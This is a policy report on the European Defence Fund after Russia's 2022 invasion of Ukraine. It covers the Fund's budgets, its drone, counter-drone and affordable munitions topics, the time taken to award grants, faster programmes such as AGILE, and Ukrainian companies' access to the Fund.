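# The European Defence Fund after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine: drones and battlefield lessons

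## What the European Defence Fund is and how it stood when the war began

The European Defence Fund is the European Union's grant programme for joint military research and development, running from January 2021 to December 2027. The European Commission, the EU's executive, manages it and awards the grants to consortia of companies, research institutes and universities from several countries. *EDF 2.0* (Taylor, 2026), a policy brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, ranks the Fund third among defence research and development budgets in the EU, behind Germany's and France's, and credits it with about half of all collaborative defence research in the bloc. By March 2026 the Fund had supported 224 projects.

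Governments designed the Fund in peacetime. Its legal basis, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), dates from 29 April 2021, ten months before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

### What the Fund pays for

The Fund finances the development of equipment but does not buy it for armies. The regulation defines a development action as work on new or upgraded defence products, "excluding the production or use of weapons". An army that wants to buy a drone prototyped in a Fund project must find the money elsewhere, usually in its national budget. The European Commission's slides for applicants, *European Defence Fund Info Days 2023* (2023), describe member states as the "sole acquirers".

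The Fund gives grants for research actions and development actions. Both can include studies and design work, but only research actions may generate new knowledge. Only development actions may pay for a system prototype (a model that can show its performance in an operational environment), testing, qualification (proof that a design meets its specified requirements) and certification by a national authority, although research actions can include partial tests to reduce technical risk.

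Because of that overlap, a project labelled "development" may not involve building anything. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 30.6.2021* (2021), which adopted the Fund's first work programme, contains a development topic on stratospheric unmanned aircraft that was limited to studies and design. A topic on ground robots in the same programme called for a prototype.

The Fund covers a smaller share of costs once a project reaches the prototype stage. The regulation lets it cover up to 100% of eligible costs for most activities, but only 20% for prototyping and 80% for testing, qualification and certification. Bonuses can raise these rates by up to 35 percentage points, for example where small firms do a good share of the work or where the project belongs to Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), the framework in which groups of member states run joint defence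 projects. With the maximum bonus, the Fund can pay 55% of the eligible costs of a prototype, and governments or the companies themselves have to supply the rest.

From the prototype stage onwards, a consortium must also provide documents from national authorities showing that at least two countries intend to buy the product or use the technology in a coordinated way. Taylor points out that these documents do not bind countries to adopt or scale up anything, so even a successful project can stall between prototype and production. No Fund project had been completed by the time of the Commission's evaluation in June 2025.

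### From capability priorities to a signed grant

The yearly cycle starts with what governments say their forces lack. Member states agree common priorities in the Capability Development Plan, drawn up through the European Defence Agency, the EU body for military cooperation. The first work programme was based on the June 2018 plan.

The Commission then settles the subjects for the coming year with the Programme Committee, made up of representatives of the member states and associated countries. The European Defence Agency and the EU's diplomatic service also take part, according to the European Commission's *The European Defence Fund in detail*. The resulting work programme sets out the call topics and budgets. The Commission adopts it as a formal decision after the committee gives its opinion.

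The Commission then issues calls for proposals. In 2023 it published the topics on 30 March and gave consortia until 22 November to bid. Independent experts help to score the bids on six criteria, including technical excellence, the benefit to European industry and the creation of new cross-border cooperation. Bids also undergo an ethics screening, and the regulation excludes lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people.

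The committee of national representatives must also approve the list of winners. Brehon (2025), in *Unsettling shifts in the European Defence Fund*, argues that this procedure favours spreading money across countries over concentrating it on the most capable firms. After the award decision, the Commission and the consortium negotiate a grant agreement, and then the project can begin.

The European Commission lays out each work programme over three calendar years, with preparation in the first, adoption and calls for proposals in the second, and grants signed before the end of the third. On this schedule, a drone that proved its worth at the front in spring 2022 could have shaped the 2023 work programme, and the resulting grant could have been signed as late as December 2024, with the engineering work still to come. Taylor contrasts this with Ukrainian manufacturers, whose engineers worked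 alongside frontline units and fielded changes within weeks.

Forming a consortium also takes time. It must ordinarily include at least three eligible organisations from at least three member states or associated countries. At least three of them, from at least two countries, must be independent of one another, so a large group cannot meet the requirement with only its own subsidiaries.

The regulation lifts this requirement for studies and for disruptive technologies, meaning those that could radically change how armed forces operate. For disruptive technologies, the 2021 work programme instead required only two independent organisations from two countries.

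Participants must be based and managed in the EU or an associated country. A company controlled from outside these countries needs security guarantees approved by its host government. Norway was the only associated country until the Fund's rules changed in December 2025 to admit Ukraine.

### Why official totals differ

The fund's original budget was €7.953 billion, about a third of it for research and two-thirds for development. The European Commission's *Defence Industry* (2021), the announcement that opened the first calls, gives this figure, which is commonly rounded to €8 billion. Current official pages give at least three other figures.

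The highest budget figure for the Fund is the €9.453 billion set in law by a 2024 amendment, which added €1.5 billion under the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), an EU scheme to steer money towards critical technologies. The extra money was earmarked for the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) rather than for more Fund projects, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service.

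Other programmes took money as well. In its interim evaluation of June 2025, the European Commission lists €400 million for the satellite communications programme IRIS², €260 million for ASAP, a scheme to expand ammunition production, and €10 million for EDIRPA, which encouraged joint purchasing. In billions of euros, the sum runs:

7.953 + 1.5 − 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.26 − 0.01 = 7.283

This matches the "nearly €7.3 billion" on the Commission's main page about the Fund. However, the same sentence on that page still divides the money into €2.7 billion for research and €5.3 billion for development, which adds up to €8 billion.

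The European Commission's page about defence support for Ukraine gives the €8.4 billion figure without explaining it. No combination of the additions and transfers above produces that total. With the STEP money and the three smaller transfers it would be €8.78 billion, and without the STEP money it never exceeds €7.95 billion. The better figure for what the Fund can spend on its own projects is about €7.3 billion. The Commission had already committed almost €6.5 billion of that by early 2026, which leaves around €0.8 billion.

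Two other sources of EU money are easy to confuse with the Fund. EDIP has €1.5 billion for 2025 to 2027 to support the production and joint purchase of weapons, according to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel's *EU Military Spending Factsheet 1* (2026). The Ukraine Support Loan, adopted in February 2026, lends Ukraine up to €90 billion, of which €60 billion is for its defence capabilities and arms industry and €30 billion for keeping the state running. The Commission has proposed moving defence research and development after 2027 into a European Competitiveness Fund of about €410 billion, including €125 billion for defence and space.

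### Drones, counter-drone systems and ground robots before February 2022

The EU was paying for military drones well before the invasion, at first through two smaller programmes that led to the Fund. The Preparatory Action on Defence Research had €90 million for 2017 to 2019. The European Defence Industrial Development Programme had €500 million for 2019 and 2020 and covered design and prototyping.

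The table below draws on the award lists in the European Commission's *European Defence Industrial Development Programme 2019* (2020) and *European Defence Industrial Development Programme 2020* (2021). The entry for the naval project OCEAN2020 comes from the European Defence Agency's *OCEAN2020* (2019). For most projects, the Commission published the total cost, including money from governments and companies, rather than the individual grant.

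| Project | Purpose | Year of award | EU grant (€m) | Total cost (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN2020 | Naval surveillance with unmanned vehicles | 2018 | 35.5 | – |
| iMUGS | Modular ground robot | 2020 | 30.6 | 32.6 |
| EUDAAS | Collision avoidance for drones in shared airspace | 2020 | – | 27.4 |
| LOTUS | Tactical drone that is hard to detect | 2020 | – | 9.7 |
| DRONEDGE-E | Autonomous control of drone swarms | 2020 | – | 1.9 |
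| Eurodrone | Large long-endurance drone | 2021 | 100 | – |
| JEY-CUAS | Counter-drone system | 2021 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
| MUSHER | Teaming of crewed and uncrewed aircraft | 2021 | – | 13.7 |
| USSPS | Unmanned platforms for watching the sea | 2021 | – | 19.5 |
| SEANICE | Submarine hunting with crewed and uncrewed craft | 2021 | – | 11.6 |
| SIGNAL | Signals-intelligence payload for tactical drones | 2021 | – | 3.1 |
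| ALTISS | Swarm of affordable surveillance drones | 2021 | – | 3.0 |

In March 2019, the European Commission proposed giving Eurodrone a €100 million grant without a competition. When it confirmed the award in June 2021, it put total EU investment in drones at more than €135 million. Roughly three-quarters of that money went to this one large aircraft, which is very unlike the small, expendable drones that both sides in Ukraine came to rely on.

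The small-drone projects cost a few million euros each and were mostly for watching and listening. ALTISS was the closest to the later interest in large numbers of cheap drones. Its aim was an automated swarm of affordable drones, but for surveillance and target acquisition to protect troops. None of the listed projects was for an inexpensive attack drone.

Autonomy, however, was already an explicit aim. DRONEDGE-E was meant to use AI-generated algorithms to run a swarm in real time with no single point of failure. In November 2019, the 42 partners in OCEAN2020, led by the Italian company Leonardo, held a demonstration in the Mediterranean with two scenarios, stopping a threatening vessel and intercepting a ship laying mines. One aim, according to the European Defence Agency (2019), was to highlight "collaborative autonomy" between unmanned vehicles. According to the agency's *Preparatory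 Action on Defence Research* (2020), its last round of research awards, worth just over €19 million for seven projects, also included work on common standards for unmanned systems. The inclusion of swarms or autonomous functions in a later call is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the war prompted it.

Member states had also begun counter-drone work, setting up a joint project in November 2018 to protect troops abroad and sites at home against very small drones, according to PESCO's *Counter Unmanned Aerial System (C-UAS)* (2025). JEY-CUAS grew out of that priority. Its €13.5 million grant was under a tenth of the €158.3 million that the Commission awarded by competition in that round. The Commission described the project as paving the way for a joint capability, not as supplying one.

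The Fund's first work programme, adopted on 30 June 2021, is the clearest point of comparison because its topics and proposals were fixed before the invasion. It offered €1.2 billion through 23 calls covering 37 topics, and the European Commission's *European Defence Fund Info Day 2021* (2021) gives 9 December 2021 as the deadline for bids. After the invasion, the Commission selected 60 projects from 142 bids.

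Unmanned systems were a modest part of that programme. The ground-robot topic shared a €150 million call with armoured vehicles and a system for precision strikes beyond the line of sight. The robot topic excluded purely unmanned tracked vehicles of the kind the forerunner programme had already funded. The stratospheric drone topic shared €70 million with military communications. Another €150 million call covered cockpit aids and a common standard for air combat, both with some provision for uncrewed aircraft. These amounts are ceilings for whole calls, so they do not show how much the Commission meant to spend on drones or robots alone.

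The full list of topics in the European Commission's *European Defence Fund (EDF) Calls 2021* (2021) includes none dedicated to counter-drone systems or loitering munitions, which stay over an area looking for targets and can be directed to attack one. Small firms could still propose either under the open calls, which had no set theme but offered at most €4 million per project.

Most of the money, around €700 million, was for large platforms and systems such as fighter aircraft, ground vehicle fleets, warships and missile defence. To help pay for them, the Commission planned to take €290 million from the following year's budget, subject to a separate financing decision. Of this, €109 million was for the air combat call, €109 million for the ground combat call that included the robots, and €72 million for a missile interceptor. So when Russia invaded in February 2022, the Commission had already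 earmarked a good part of that year's budget.

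## Drones, counter-drone systems and cheap munitions in the Fund's calls

The Fund pays for single-use drones, drones that return, and equipment that stops both. The European Commission's *2025 call topics description* (2025) includes first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot steers by live video, among loitering munitions. A small unmanned combat aircraft, by contrast, drops a lethal payload and flies back. Price matters so much for loitering munitions because each attack uses up the whole aircraft.

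A counter-drone system detects, tracks and stops hostile drones, usually by combining sensors such as radar with a jammer, an interceptor or some other way of bringing them down. We can therefore infer little about counter-drone funding from funding for attack drones, and the two have not risen and fallen together in the Fund's recent programmes.

### Topics and sums from 2022 to 2026

On the Fund's three-year cycle, preparation for the 2022 round began in 2021, before the invasion, so that round is a poor guide to the war's influence. Commission slides in SBRA's *European Defence Fund 2025* put it at €0.83 billion for 41 projects. The 2023 round was larger, at €1.135 billion for 56 projects, and included a topic on counter-drone systems, which the 2021 programme had lacked.

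From 2024, the topics more closely match the equipment both sides use in Ukraine. The 2024 sums in the table are grants, taken from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision establishing the list of proposals selected for funding* (2025). The sums for 2025 and 2026 are topic budgets, which are the amounts the Commission offered rather than the amounts projects received.

| Year | Subject of the topic | EU money (€m) | Projects selected |
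|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Small drones | 21.1 | Small UAS, VANTAGE |
| 2024 | Ground robots | 50.0 | iMUGS2 |
| 2024 | Intelligent ammunition | 29.6 | NINJA2 |
| 2024 | Autonomous drone navigation | 26.7 | NAVISENSE-X, ORIGAMI, SNADE, SWARMER, ORDEAL |
| 2025 | Drone-based affordable mass munitions | 49.0 | EURODAMM, LUMINA, SKYRAPTOR, TALON |
| 2025 | Counter-battery technologies | 20.0 | – |
| 2026 | Radar against hypersonic weapons and drones | 20.0 | Results due by March 2027 |

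Kapamed International, a Romanian firm, coordinates the small-drone project Small UAS (€11.0 million), and the Latvian mobile phone operator Latvijas Mobilais Telefons coordinates the other, VANTAGE (€10.1 million). Neither coordinator is a large arms company. Both projects are development actions, so they are allowed to build prototypes, but their budgets suggest they will spend little on them. The grants cover 94% of the projects' combined costs, while the Fund ordinarily pays at most 55% of the cost of a prototype. If that limit applies here, prototypes can make up at most about 14% of the spending, and the rest must go to activities the Fund supports at higher rates, such as studies and design.

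The ground-robot grant continued work that began before the invasion. iMUGS2, led by the Estonian robot maker Milrem, received €50.0 million, compared with €30.6 million for the original iMUGS in 2020.

The intelligent ammunition topic covered guided mortar and artillery rounds, missiles and "other munitions with loitering capabilities", according to the tender-listing service DevelopmentAid. Its aims included more affordable weapons and accuracy where an enemy jams satellite navigation. The German manufacturer Rheinmetall leads the winning project, NINJA2. *European Defence Fund funnels money to drones, hypersonic defense, AI* (Defense News, 2025) describes it as a precision munition that cannot be jammed. NINJA2 is a research action, so its funding cannot pay for a system prototype.

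The navigation topic also addresses jamming. Four teams received just under €5 million each to work on drones that can navigate using several sensors. The fifth grant, €7.0 million, went to ORDEAL to organise the technological challenge, in which competing teams test their systems in a common environment.

Together these four topics received €127 million, about 14% of the €883 million the Commission awarded in that decision. ENGRT II, a helicopter project led by Airbus, received €100 million, nearly five times as much as the two small-drone projects combined.

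The Commission received more good bids than it could fund, so a lack of them does not explain the balance. Its reserve list of proposals that met the criteria but for which it had no money included a second ground-robot project, a second ammunition project and two more navigation projects, which together had asked for about €90 million.

### The 2025 topic on affordable mass munitions

The war's influence is clearest in "Drone-based affordable mass munitions", a topic that the Commission adopted on 29 January 2025. The Commission justified it by citing the war as evidence that defeating a conventional army requires very large quantities of ammunition. Loitering munitions and small combat drones have spread across the battlefield alongside artillery shells, and they substantially affect ground operations when armies use them in large numbers. Most of the research on them has taken place outside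 the EU. The Commission concluded that European countries must quickly create the conditions to develop and field affordable versions, while also increasing production of conventional ammunition such as 155 mm shells.

Each bid had to address at least one of three range classes:

- 5 to 10 km, against infantry and other unarmoured or armoured targets
- 10 to 50 km, against unarmoured and armoured targets
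- 50 to 200 km, against the same kinds of target

Weapons in every class had to work under heavy electronic attack. The Commission also wanted them to navigate without satellite signals and to fly in swarms, mixed with decoys, to overwhelm enemy air defences. Bidders could not propose fully autonomous weapons.

Unlike many development topics, this one requires both prototyping and testing. The prototype must reach technology readiness level 7, which on the usual nine-step scale means a demonstration in an operational environment. Consortia must also study how to make the weapon in quantity and where the critical components and raw materials would come from. Qualification and certification are optional, so a project can meet all its obligations with a prototype that no national authority has certified for use.

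To count as "affordable", the weapon should be cheap to mass-produce compared with precision-guided weapons of similar range and effect, but the functional requirements set no maximum price or monthly output. Because guided missiles can be very expensive, this standard is easy to meet, and each consortium is left to decide what price would let an army afford to lose thousands of the weapons.

The Commission was also less strict about Ukrainian experience than its reasoning would suggest. Analysis of the war's lessons, in particular how the two sides use loitering munitions and small combat drones, is among the tasks that proposals "should" cover, not those they "must" cover. Consortia must, however, hold at least one competition for small outside firms, and Ukrainian companies may enter.

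The topic had a budget of €49 million and a ceiling of €9.8 million per project, according to DevelopmentAid's *Drone-based affordable mass munitions* (2025), enough for five projects at that ceiling. The call closed on 16 October 2025 with 23 proposals, some of them for a space topic in the same call. Welcomeurope's *European Defence Fund* gives a budget of €98 million for the whole call, split equally between the two topics.

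The drone munitions topic accounts for about 4.6% of the €1,065 million in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on the financing of the European Defence Fund* (2025). In the same programme, the Commission set aside €20 million for counter-battery research, which covers ways to find and destroy enemy artillery, on the grounds that artillery still causes most of the losses between opposing armies. It set aside another €10 million for unmanned vehicles and automated methods to assess and evacuate the wounded. The three topics total €79 million, the same amount the Commission offered for a single topic on armoured vehicles.

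### The selection of April 2026

The Commission announced the results of the 2025 calls in April 2026. It chose 57 projects, 32 for development and 25 for research, from a record 410 proposals. Defense News counted at least four on loitering munitions and the mass production of affordable drones: EURODAMM, LUMINA, SKYRAPTOR and TALON. If each received the maximum of €9.8 million, the four would take €39.2 million of the topic's budget, leaving room for a fifth project.

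Kurzy.cz's *Commission to invest €1.07 billion in 57 defence projects*, a copy of the Commission's press release, divides the money into €675 million for development and €332 million for research. These amounts add up to €1.007 billion, about €63 million less than the €1.07 billion in the headline.

The 57 projects share about €1.01 billion, which is less than the headline figure of €1.07 billion. The most likely explanation is that the headline figure includes two more projects, which the European Commission selected in a separate decision under a call for medical countermeasures, according to a footnote in its *EDF 2025 Call Results*. The footnote doesn't give a sum for them, so they may not account for the whole gap. The headline figure also matches the ceiling for the entire 2025 programme, €1.065 billion, after rounding.

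In April 2026, EURODAMM and the other selected projects were still proposals and had delivered nothing to armed forces. The Commission planned to sign the grant agreements by the end of the year.

The Commission applies the drone label broadly. For example, it presented a project called AETHER as support for the European Drone Defence Initiative, one of four "flagships" meant to improve Europe's readiness for war, but neither of its descriptions of the project mentions equipment for shooting drones down. According to the press release, AETHER will develop propulsion and thermal management systems, while the results factsheet has it designing and demonstrating an unmanned aircraft with endurance, autonomy and stealth. The press release's description closely matches a €49 million topic in the work programme on propulsion and energy management for fighter aircraft, with possible use in unmanned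 ones.

### Developing ammunition and producing it

None of the Fund's munitions projects can pay for a production line. NINJA2 is research into better guidance, and the drone munitions topic covers only prototypes and studies of how they might be manufactured. The EU had to fund production separately, partly with money taken from the Fund.

The EU moved €260 million from the Fund to ASAP, the 2023 Act in Support of Ammunition Production. That is more than five times the budget of the drone munitions topic and about twice what the Commission awarded under the four 2024 topics in the table. In money terms, then, one of the war's largest effects on the Fund was to divert research and development money to help factories make more ammunition sooner.

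The production effort has since continued under EDIP. In October 2026 the Commission awarded €168.2 million to eight projects that make propellants, explosives and related components, according to The Brussels Times' *EU invests €168 million to slash weapons manufacturing delays by 90%* (2026). From 2027 the projects should allow a yearly output of 200,000 warheads for loitering munitions and 60 million rounds of ammunition. These are forecasts of capacity, and the warheads still need drones to carry them, but the planned output is far larger than anything the Fund's prototype projects can deliver.

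### How far the money has shifted

Defense News took the four munitions projects as a sign that the Fund was moving to "21st-century warfare". There is some evidence for this. Before the invasion, none of the EU's listed drone projects was for an inexpensive attack drone. In 2025 the Commission gave such drones their own topic and explicitly used Ukraine to justify it.

But the number of projects exaggerates the change. The Commission capped each munitions grant at a fifth of the topic's €49 million budget, so the money was split among several small projects. It offered the same amount for aircraft propulsion and expected to fund one project. Cheap attack drones accounted for under 5% of the 2025 round's money, although the number of projects makes them look like a leading priority.

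The evidence for a shift is even weaker for counter-drone systems. The 2025 programme had no topic under air and missile defence, the category where one would expect to find them. The Commission did list counter-drone systems among the fields that the 2025 winners cover, and small firms could propose them under the calls with no set theme, but neither amounts to a dedicated budget.

The Commission adopted the 2026 programme on 17 December 2025. In the trade press article *European Defence Fund research grant amounts announced*, Butterworth-Hayes called its near-absence of counter-drone work a "curious omission". The programme allocated €20 million of its roughly €1 billion to sensors that could detect drones, and the Commission expected to fund one proposal. Butterworth-Hayes found no mention of ways to stop a drone after detecting it, such as directed-energy weapons, although these technologies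 were developing fast in Ukraine.

If anything, the criticism understates the gap. The passage Butterworth-Hayes quotes covers radar against hypersonic vehicles as well as drones, so the €20 million is not all for counter-drone work. The intended result is a demonstrator, which would reduce the risks of developing a full sensor later but is still some way from equipment a unit could use.

The Commission reportedly said in the European Parliament on 15 January 2026 that many drone projects from 2025 were already under way, and that it was supporting 71 projects on unmanned systems worth over €1 billion in total. The claim that projects were under way is correct for the 2024 calls, since the European Commission (2025) announced in early December 2025 that it was signing grants for a new series of projects, including some on drones and anti-drone systems. It is not correct for the 2025 calls,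 because the Commission did not announce the winners until three months later.

The total of 71 projects is harder to interpret. The European Commission's *Commission continues to strengthen European collaborative defence research and development* (2025) puts the Fund's total up to that point at 224 projects and around €4 billion. If all 71 belong to the Fund, unmanned systems account for nearly a third of its projects and about a quarter of its money. But "unmanned systems" is a much wider category than the cheap drones used in Ukraine, and can include ground robots, naval vessels and large aircraft, some of which the EU was funding before 2022. The figure is good evidence that the Fund does not neglect unmanned systems, but it is weak evidence that the war caused the spending, and it does not rebut a complaint about counter-drone equipment in particular.

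The Fund still supports large conventional systems. Half of the 2026 budget is for major defence capabilities, including a missile interceptor, a new main battle tank, rocket artillery and a semi-autonomous naval vessel, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* (2026). Applicants submitted 612 proposals for the 2026 calls, 49% more than a year earlier.

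Only the 2027 yearly programme remains before the Fund ends that year. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced its adoption.

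## How the Fund tried to move faster and let Ukrainian companies in

A complaint that the Fund is slow can refer to any of four delays:

- time to a call: from a need at the front to a call topic that addresses it
- time to a grant: from the deadline for bids to a signed grant agreement
- time to a prototype: from the call topic to a working model
- time to use: from the call topic to equipment in soldiers' hands

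EU lawmakers and the Commission have mostly tried to shorten the time it takes to get a grant. Ukrainian companies could help reduce the other delays, because they know what the front needs and are used to changing designs quickly. Until autumn 2026, however, they could take part only in minor roles.

### The timetable of the drone munitions topic

The Commission adopted the topic on affordable mass munitions 35 months after the full-scale invasion. Some of that delay was unavoidable because armies needed time to learn which drones mattered. The table shows the timeline since then. The selection date and the plan for signing grants come from European Pravda's *EU to invest over €1 billion in 57 defence projects* (2026), and the last row assumes the projects take about two years.

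| Step | Date | Months since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Commission adopts the work programme | 29 January 2025 | 0 |
| Deadline for bids | 16 October 2025 | 8.5 |
| Commission announces the winners | 15 April 2026 | 14.5 |
| Commission and consortia sign the grants | By the end of 2026 (planned) | 23 |
| Consortia finish their prototypes | Around the end of 2028 (estimate) | 47 |

Almost half of the four years goes by before a consortium has a grant to spend. Consortia had more than six months to prepare their bids, evaluation took six months, and the Commission allowed more than eight months after the selection to negotiate and sign the agreements.

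Published figures for the Fund's speed depend on which step they measure to. The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, trade unions and civil society groups, puts the Fund's "time-to-award" at eight months (EESC, 2026). The munitions topic took six months from the deadline to the selection but could take more than 14 to reach a signed grant, so the eight-month figure is a poor guide to when engineers can start work.

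The estimate of late 2028 is for prototypes only, so delivery to a unit would come later still.

### Is the Fund too slow?

According to unconfirmed accounts of a European Parliament debate in January 2026, members objected that results due by 2030 would come too late, and the Commission replied that the Fund was designed for longer-term work.

The mini-omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), offers firmer evidence of official dissatisfaction. In its preamble, lawmakers concede that the current set of EU programmes, including the Fund, "does not provide the scale, flexibility or speed required" to support high-impact defence innovation. The passage is about small firms and start-ups, not the Fund's work on tanks or missile interceptors. Lawmakers used it to justify opening parts of the European Innovation Council, which backs young companies,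 to military technology.

The Commission's reported reply is reasonable for a tank that an army may keep for decades, but less so for FPV drones. A drone designed to resist the jamming of 2025 may face very different jamming by the end of 2028, and in the munitions topic the Commission itself called for European countries to move quickly. A stronger defence of the topic is that some of the work, such as the studies of mass production and of where to buy critical components, will stay useful longer than the drones.

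The EU can also get drones to the front much faster through the Ukraine Support Loan. It made a first payment of €3.9 billion for drones under the loan on 30 June 2026, according to the EU diplomatic service's announcement *EU launches Ukraine defence industrial partnership*. That is more than half of the Fund's seven-year budget. Buying existing drones is quicker than developing new ones, so the comparison does not show that the Fund is badly run. But it does suggest that an urgent shortage at the front is a weak argument for speeding up the Fund in particular; the better argument is that designs go out of date.

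### Simpler procedures for a small part of the budget

The mini-omnibus entered into force on 23 December 2025. One of its articles lets yearly work programmes set their own funding methods, award criteria and procedures for disruptive technologies. The stated aim is to make decisions much faster and simpler, especially for projects that are very small or need support quickly, but the regulation sets no deadline for those decisions.

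The Commission used the new freedom in February 2026 to amend that year's work programme. It halved the length of applications for calls on disruptive technologies, cut the number of award criteria and simplified the evaluation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU amends defence funding processes, sets stage for Ukraine's involvement* (2026). The Commission did not estimate how much time this would save.

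The simpler rules would probably save only a modest amount of time. If they halved the six-month evaluation in the munitions example, the prototypes would arrive after 44 months instead of 47. The rules would also apply only to topics the Commission classed as disruptive technologies. The EESC puts the share for such technologies at 4–8% of the Fund's annual budget, or roughly €40 million to €80 million in a year with a €1 billion budget.

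Shorter applications could still help a small company that has no staff to write bids. But they mainly reduce the work of applying, and the record number of bids for the 2026 calls suggests that evaluators will have a heavy workload.

Another article of the mini-omnibus now lets governments move money into the Fund from EU programmes that they manage jointly with the Commission, such as regional development funds. This could do more for prototypes, because the transferred money can cover up to 100% of the cost of prototyping, testing, qualification and certification. A consortium would then not have to wait for a defence ministry to help pay for its prototype. But a government must first give up money it could spend on something else, and the Fund must use the transfer for that country's benefit.

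In 2026, Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on a larger package, the defence readiness omnibus, which deals mainly with other causes of delay. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU agrees to accelerate defence industrial base ramp-up and simplify defence procurement*, which reproduces the Commission's reaction, describes easier transfers of military goods within the EU, simpler procurement and a limit of 42 working days for decisions on permits. If an authority misses the limit, approval is automatic. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, put the maximum wait at 100 days, compared with up to four years before.

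The Commission's summary of that deal lists no change to the Fund's calls or grants. The package could still get equipment into use sooner, because a company with a finished prototype may need a factory permit before it can make thousands of copies. Easier transfers could also help consortia move parts and test equipment between member states.

### AGILE, a faster programme outside the Fund

The EU set up a separate €115 million programme for small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, called AGILE, short for agile and rapid defence innovation. The European Commission's proposal of 25 March, *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026), justifies the programme by the accelerating pace of military innovation. Negotiators reached a deal on 15 July, according to the European Parliament's *EU defence innovation* (2026). MEPs then approved it by 536 votes to 101, with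 16 abstentions, as The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026). Final adoption followed on 12 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026).

AGILE aims to award a grant within four months of an application and to get products to armed forces within one to three years. The European Commission (2026) expects it to support 20 to 30 projects and to pay up to 100% of eligible costs. Funding would average about €4 million to €6 million per project.

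Much of the time saving should come from AGILE dropping conditions that are central to the Fund. A company can apply alone, without finding partners in other countries, and full funding means it does not have to look for co-financing. As a result, AGILE does less to make companies from different countries work together. Governments keep some influence by helping to set the problems that applicants must solve, which should also make it more likely that an army wants the result. According to *EU launches €115m bid to fast-track defence innovation by smaller firms* (The Brussels Times, 2026), the programme will also offer quick access to test facilities and introductions to large manufacturers.

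All of these times are still targets. The Commission expects to open the first call in early 2027, so products from the first grants might reach armed forces between 2028 and 2030. AGILE also brings no new money, since its budget, according to the EESC, comes entirely from the Fund, EDIP and EU space programmes. That budget is little more than a tenth of what the Fund offers in a year.

### Minor roles for Ukrainian companies

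Before association, a Ukrainian company could work for a consortium as a subcontractor or receive cascade funding from it. A consortium member pays a subcontractor to do a defined job. Under cascade funding, the consortium runs its own small competition and passes part of its grant to the winners. In both cases, the consortium decides what work it needs, and the Ukrainian company does not sign the grant agreement with the Commission.

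STRATUS, a project selected in April 2026 to develop AI-based cyber defences for drone swarms, has a Ukrainian subcontractor. The Commission said the subcontractor would bring direct battlefield experience, but did not name the company or give the value of its contract.

The January 2025 work programme introduced cascade funding, in which a project passes on part of its grant to other firms. Ukrainian companies can apply for up to €60,000 each in the munitions projects' competitions for small firms. If a project made ten awards of that size, it would pass on €600,000, about 6% of the €9.8 million it can receive. If all four known munitions projects did so and Ukrainian companies won every award, they would receive €2.4 million in total.

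That may be enough for a company to adapt a component or run a short trial, but it is very little for one whose experience is supposed to shape the whole weapon. The competitions also depend on grants that the Commission planned to sign only by the end of 2026, so the money could hardly have reached Ukrainian firms in the first year and a half after the programme opened to them.

In May 2026, Arsen Prykhodko, a director at the Ukrainian drone maker Athlon Avia, said that Ukrainian companies could join only as "third-party participants" with up to €60,000 (UNN, *Ukrainian defense companies have received new funding opportunities from the EU*). Prykhodko did not mention subcontracting, but the statement is good evidence that Ukrainian firms still could not become full members five months after the mini-omnibus took effect.

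### When Ukraine's association began

A full member of a consortium signs the grant agreement, receives its own share of the budget and helps decide what to build. The mini-omnibus made full membership possible for Ukrainian companies by adding Ukraine to the countries that may join the Fund. It left the EU and Ukraine to agree on the conditions under their existing Association Agreement. After negotiators agreed on the text, European Interest's *Commission welcomes political agreement* accurately described it as "opening the possibility" of Ukrainian participation.

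Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, and Kubilius signed the agreement on the Fund in Kyiv on 13 July 2026. It was to enter into force only after the Ukrainian parliament ratified it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defence companies to gain access to EU programmes*. Parliament ratified it on 16 September, according to Europa Press's *El Parlamento ucraniano ratifica la adhesión de Kiev* (2026). The bill received 312 votes, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had signed it by 2 October, the Ukrainian outlet Центр журналистских расследований reported in *Украина присоединяется к Европейскому оборонному фонду* (2026).

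Agreements of this kind usually take effect once both sides have notified each other that their procedures are complete, so the date may be somewhat later than the president's signature. Going by the ministry's account, it cannot be earlier than the ratification in September.

Several official statements imply earlier dates than these. The EEAS called Ukraine "fully associated" in July, when it had only just signed. The mini-omnibus provided the legal basis for association, but Ukraine still had to conclude and ratify an agreement. The European Commission has nonetheless credited the mini-omnibus with letting Ukrainian organisations take part "on equal terms" in work on disruptive technologies.

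This also explains the conflicting claims about which funding round was the first to include Ukrainians. The 2025 round was the first with places for them as subcontractors and recipients of cascade funding, but it did not include them as full members. The Commission counted 634 participating organisations from 26 EU countries and Norway, and none from Ukraine.

It is less clear whether Ukrainian companies could receive funding from the 2026 round as full members, because that depends on how the agreement treats calls that opened before ratification. Ukraine's defence ministry mentions the round's budget of more than €1 billion when it describes the benefits of joining. The Commission adopted the 2026 programme two days before the mini-omnibus became law, then amended it in February to match the new law.

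The 2027 round, the Fund's last, will be the first to open after ratification. On the usual cycle, the Commission would sign that round's grants by the end of 2028. A Ukrainian company that joined a winning consortium in 2027 might therefore not start funded work until almost seven years after the invasion.

### Testing, vetting and ownership

Association should also make it easier to test equipment in Ukraine. Horizon Europe Ukraine's *A new stage of integration* says that all activities in the Fund's projects, including tests and trials, may now take place there. The Fund's rules ordinarily require consortia to use facilities in the EU or an associated country, so this change, like full membership, had to wait for the agreement to take effect. Testing there could shorten development considerably if engineers can try a drone against current Russian jamming and fix it within days.

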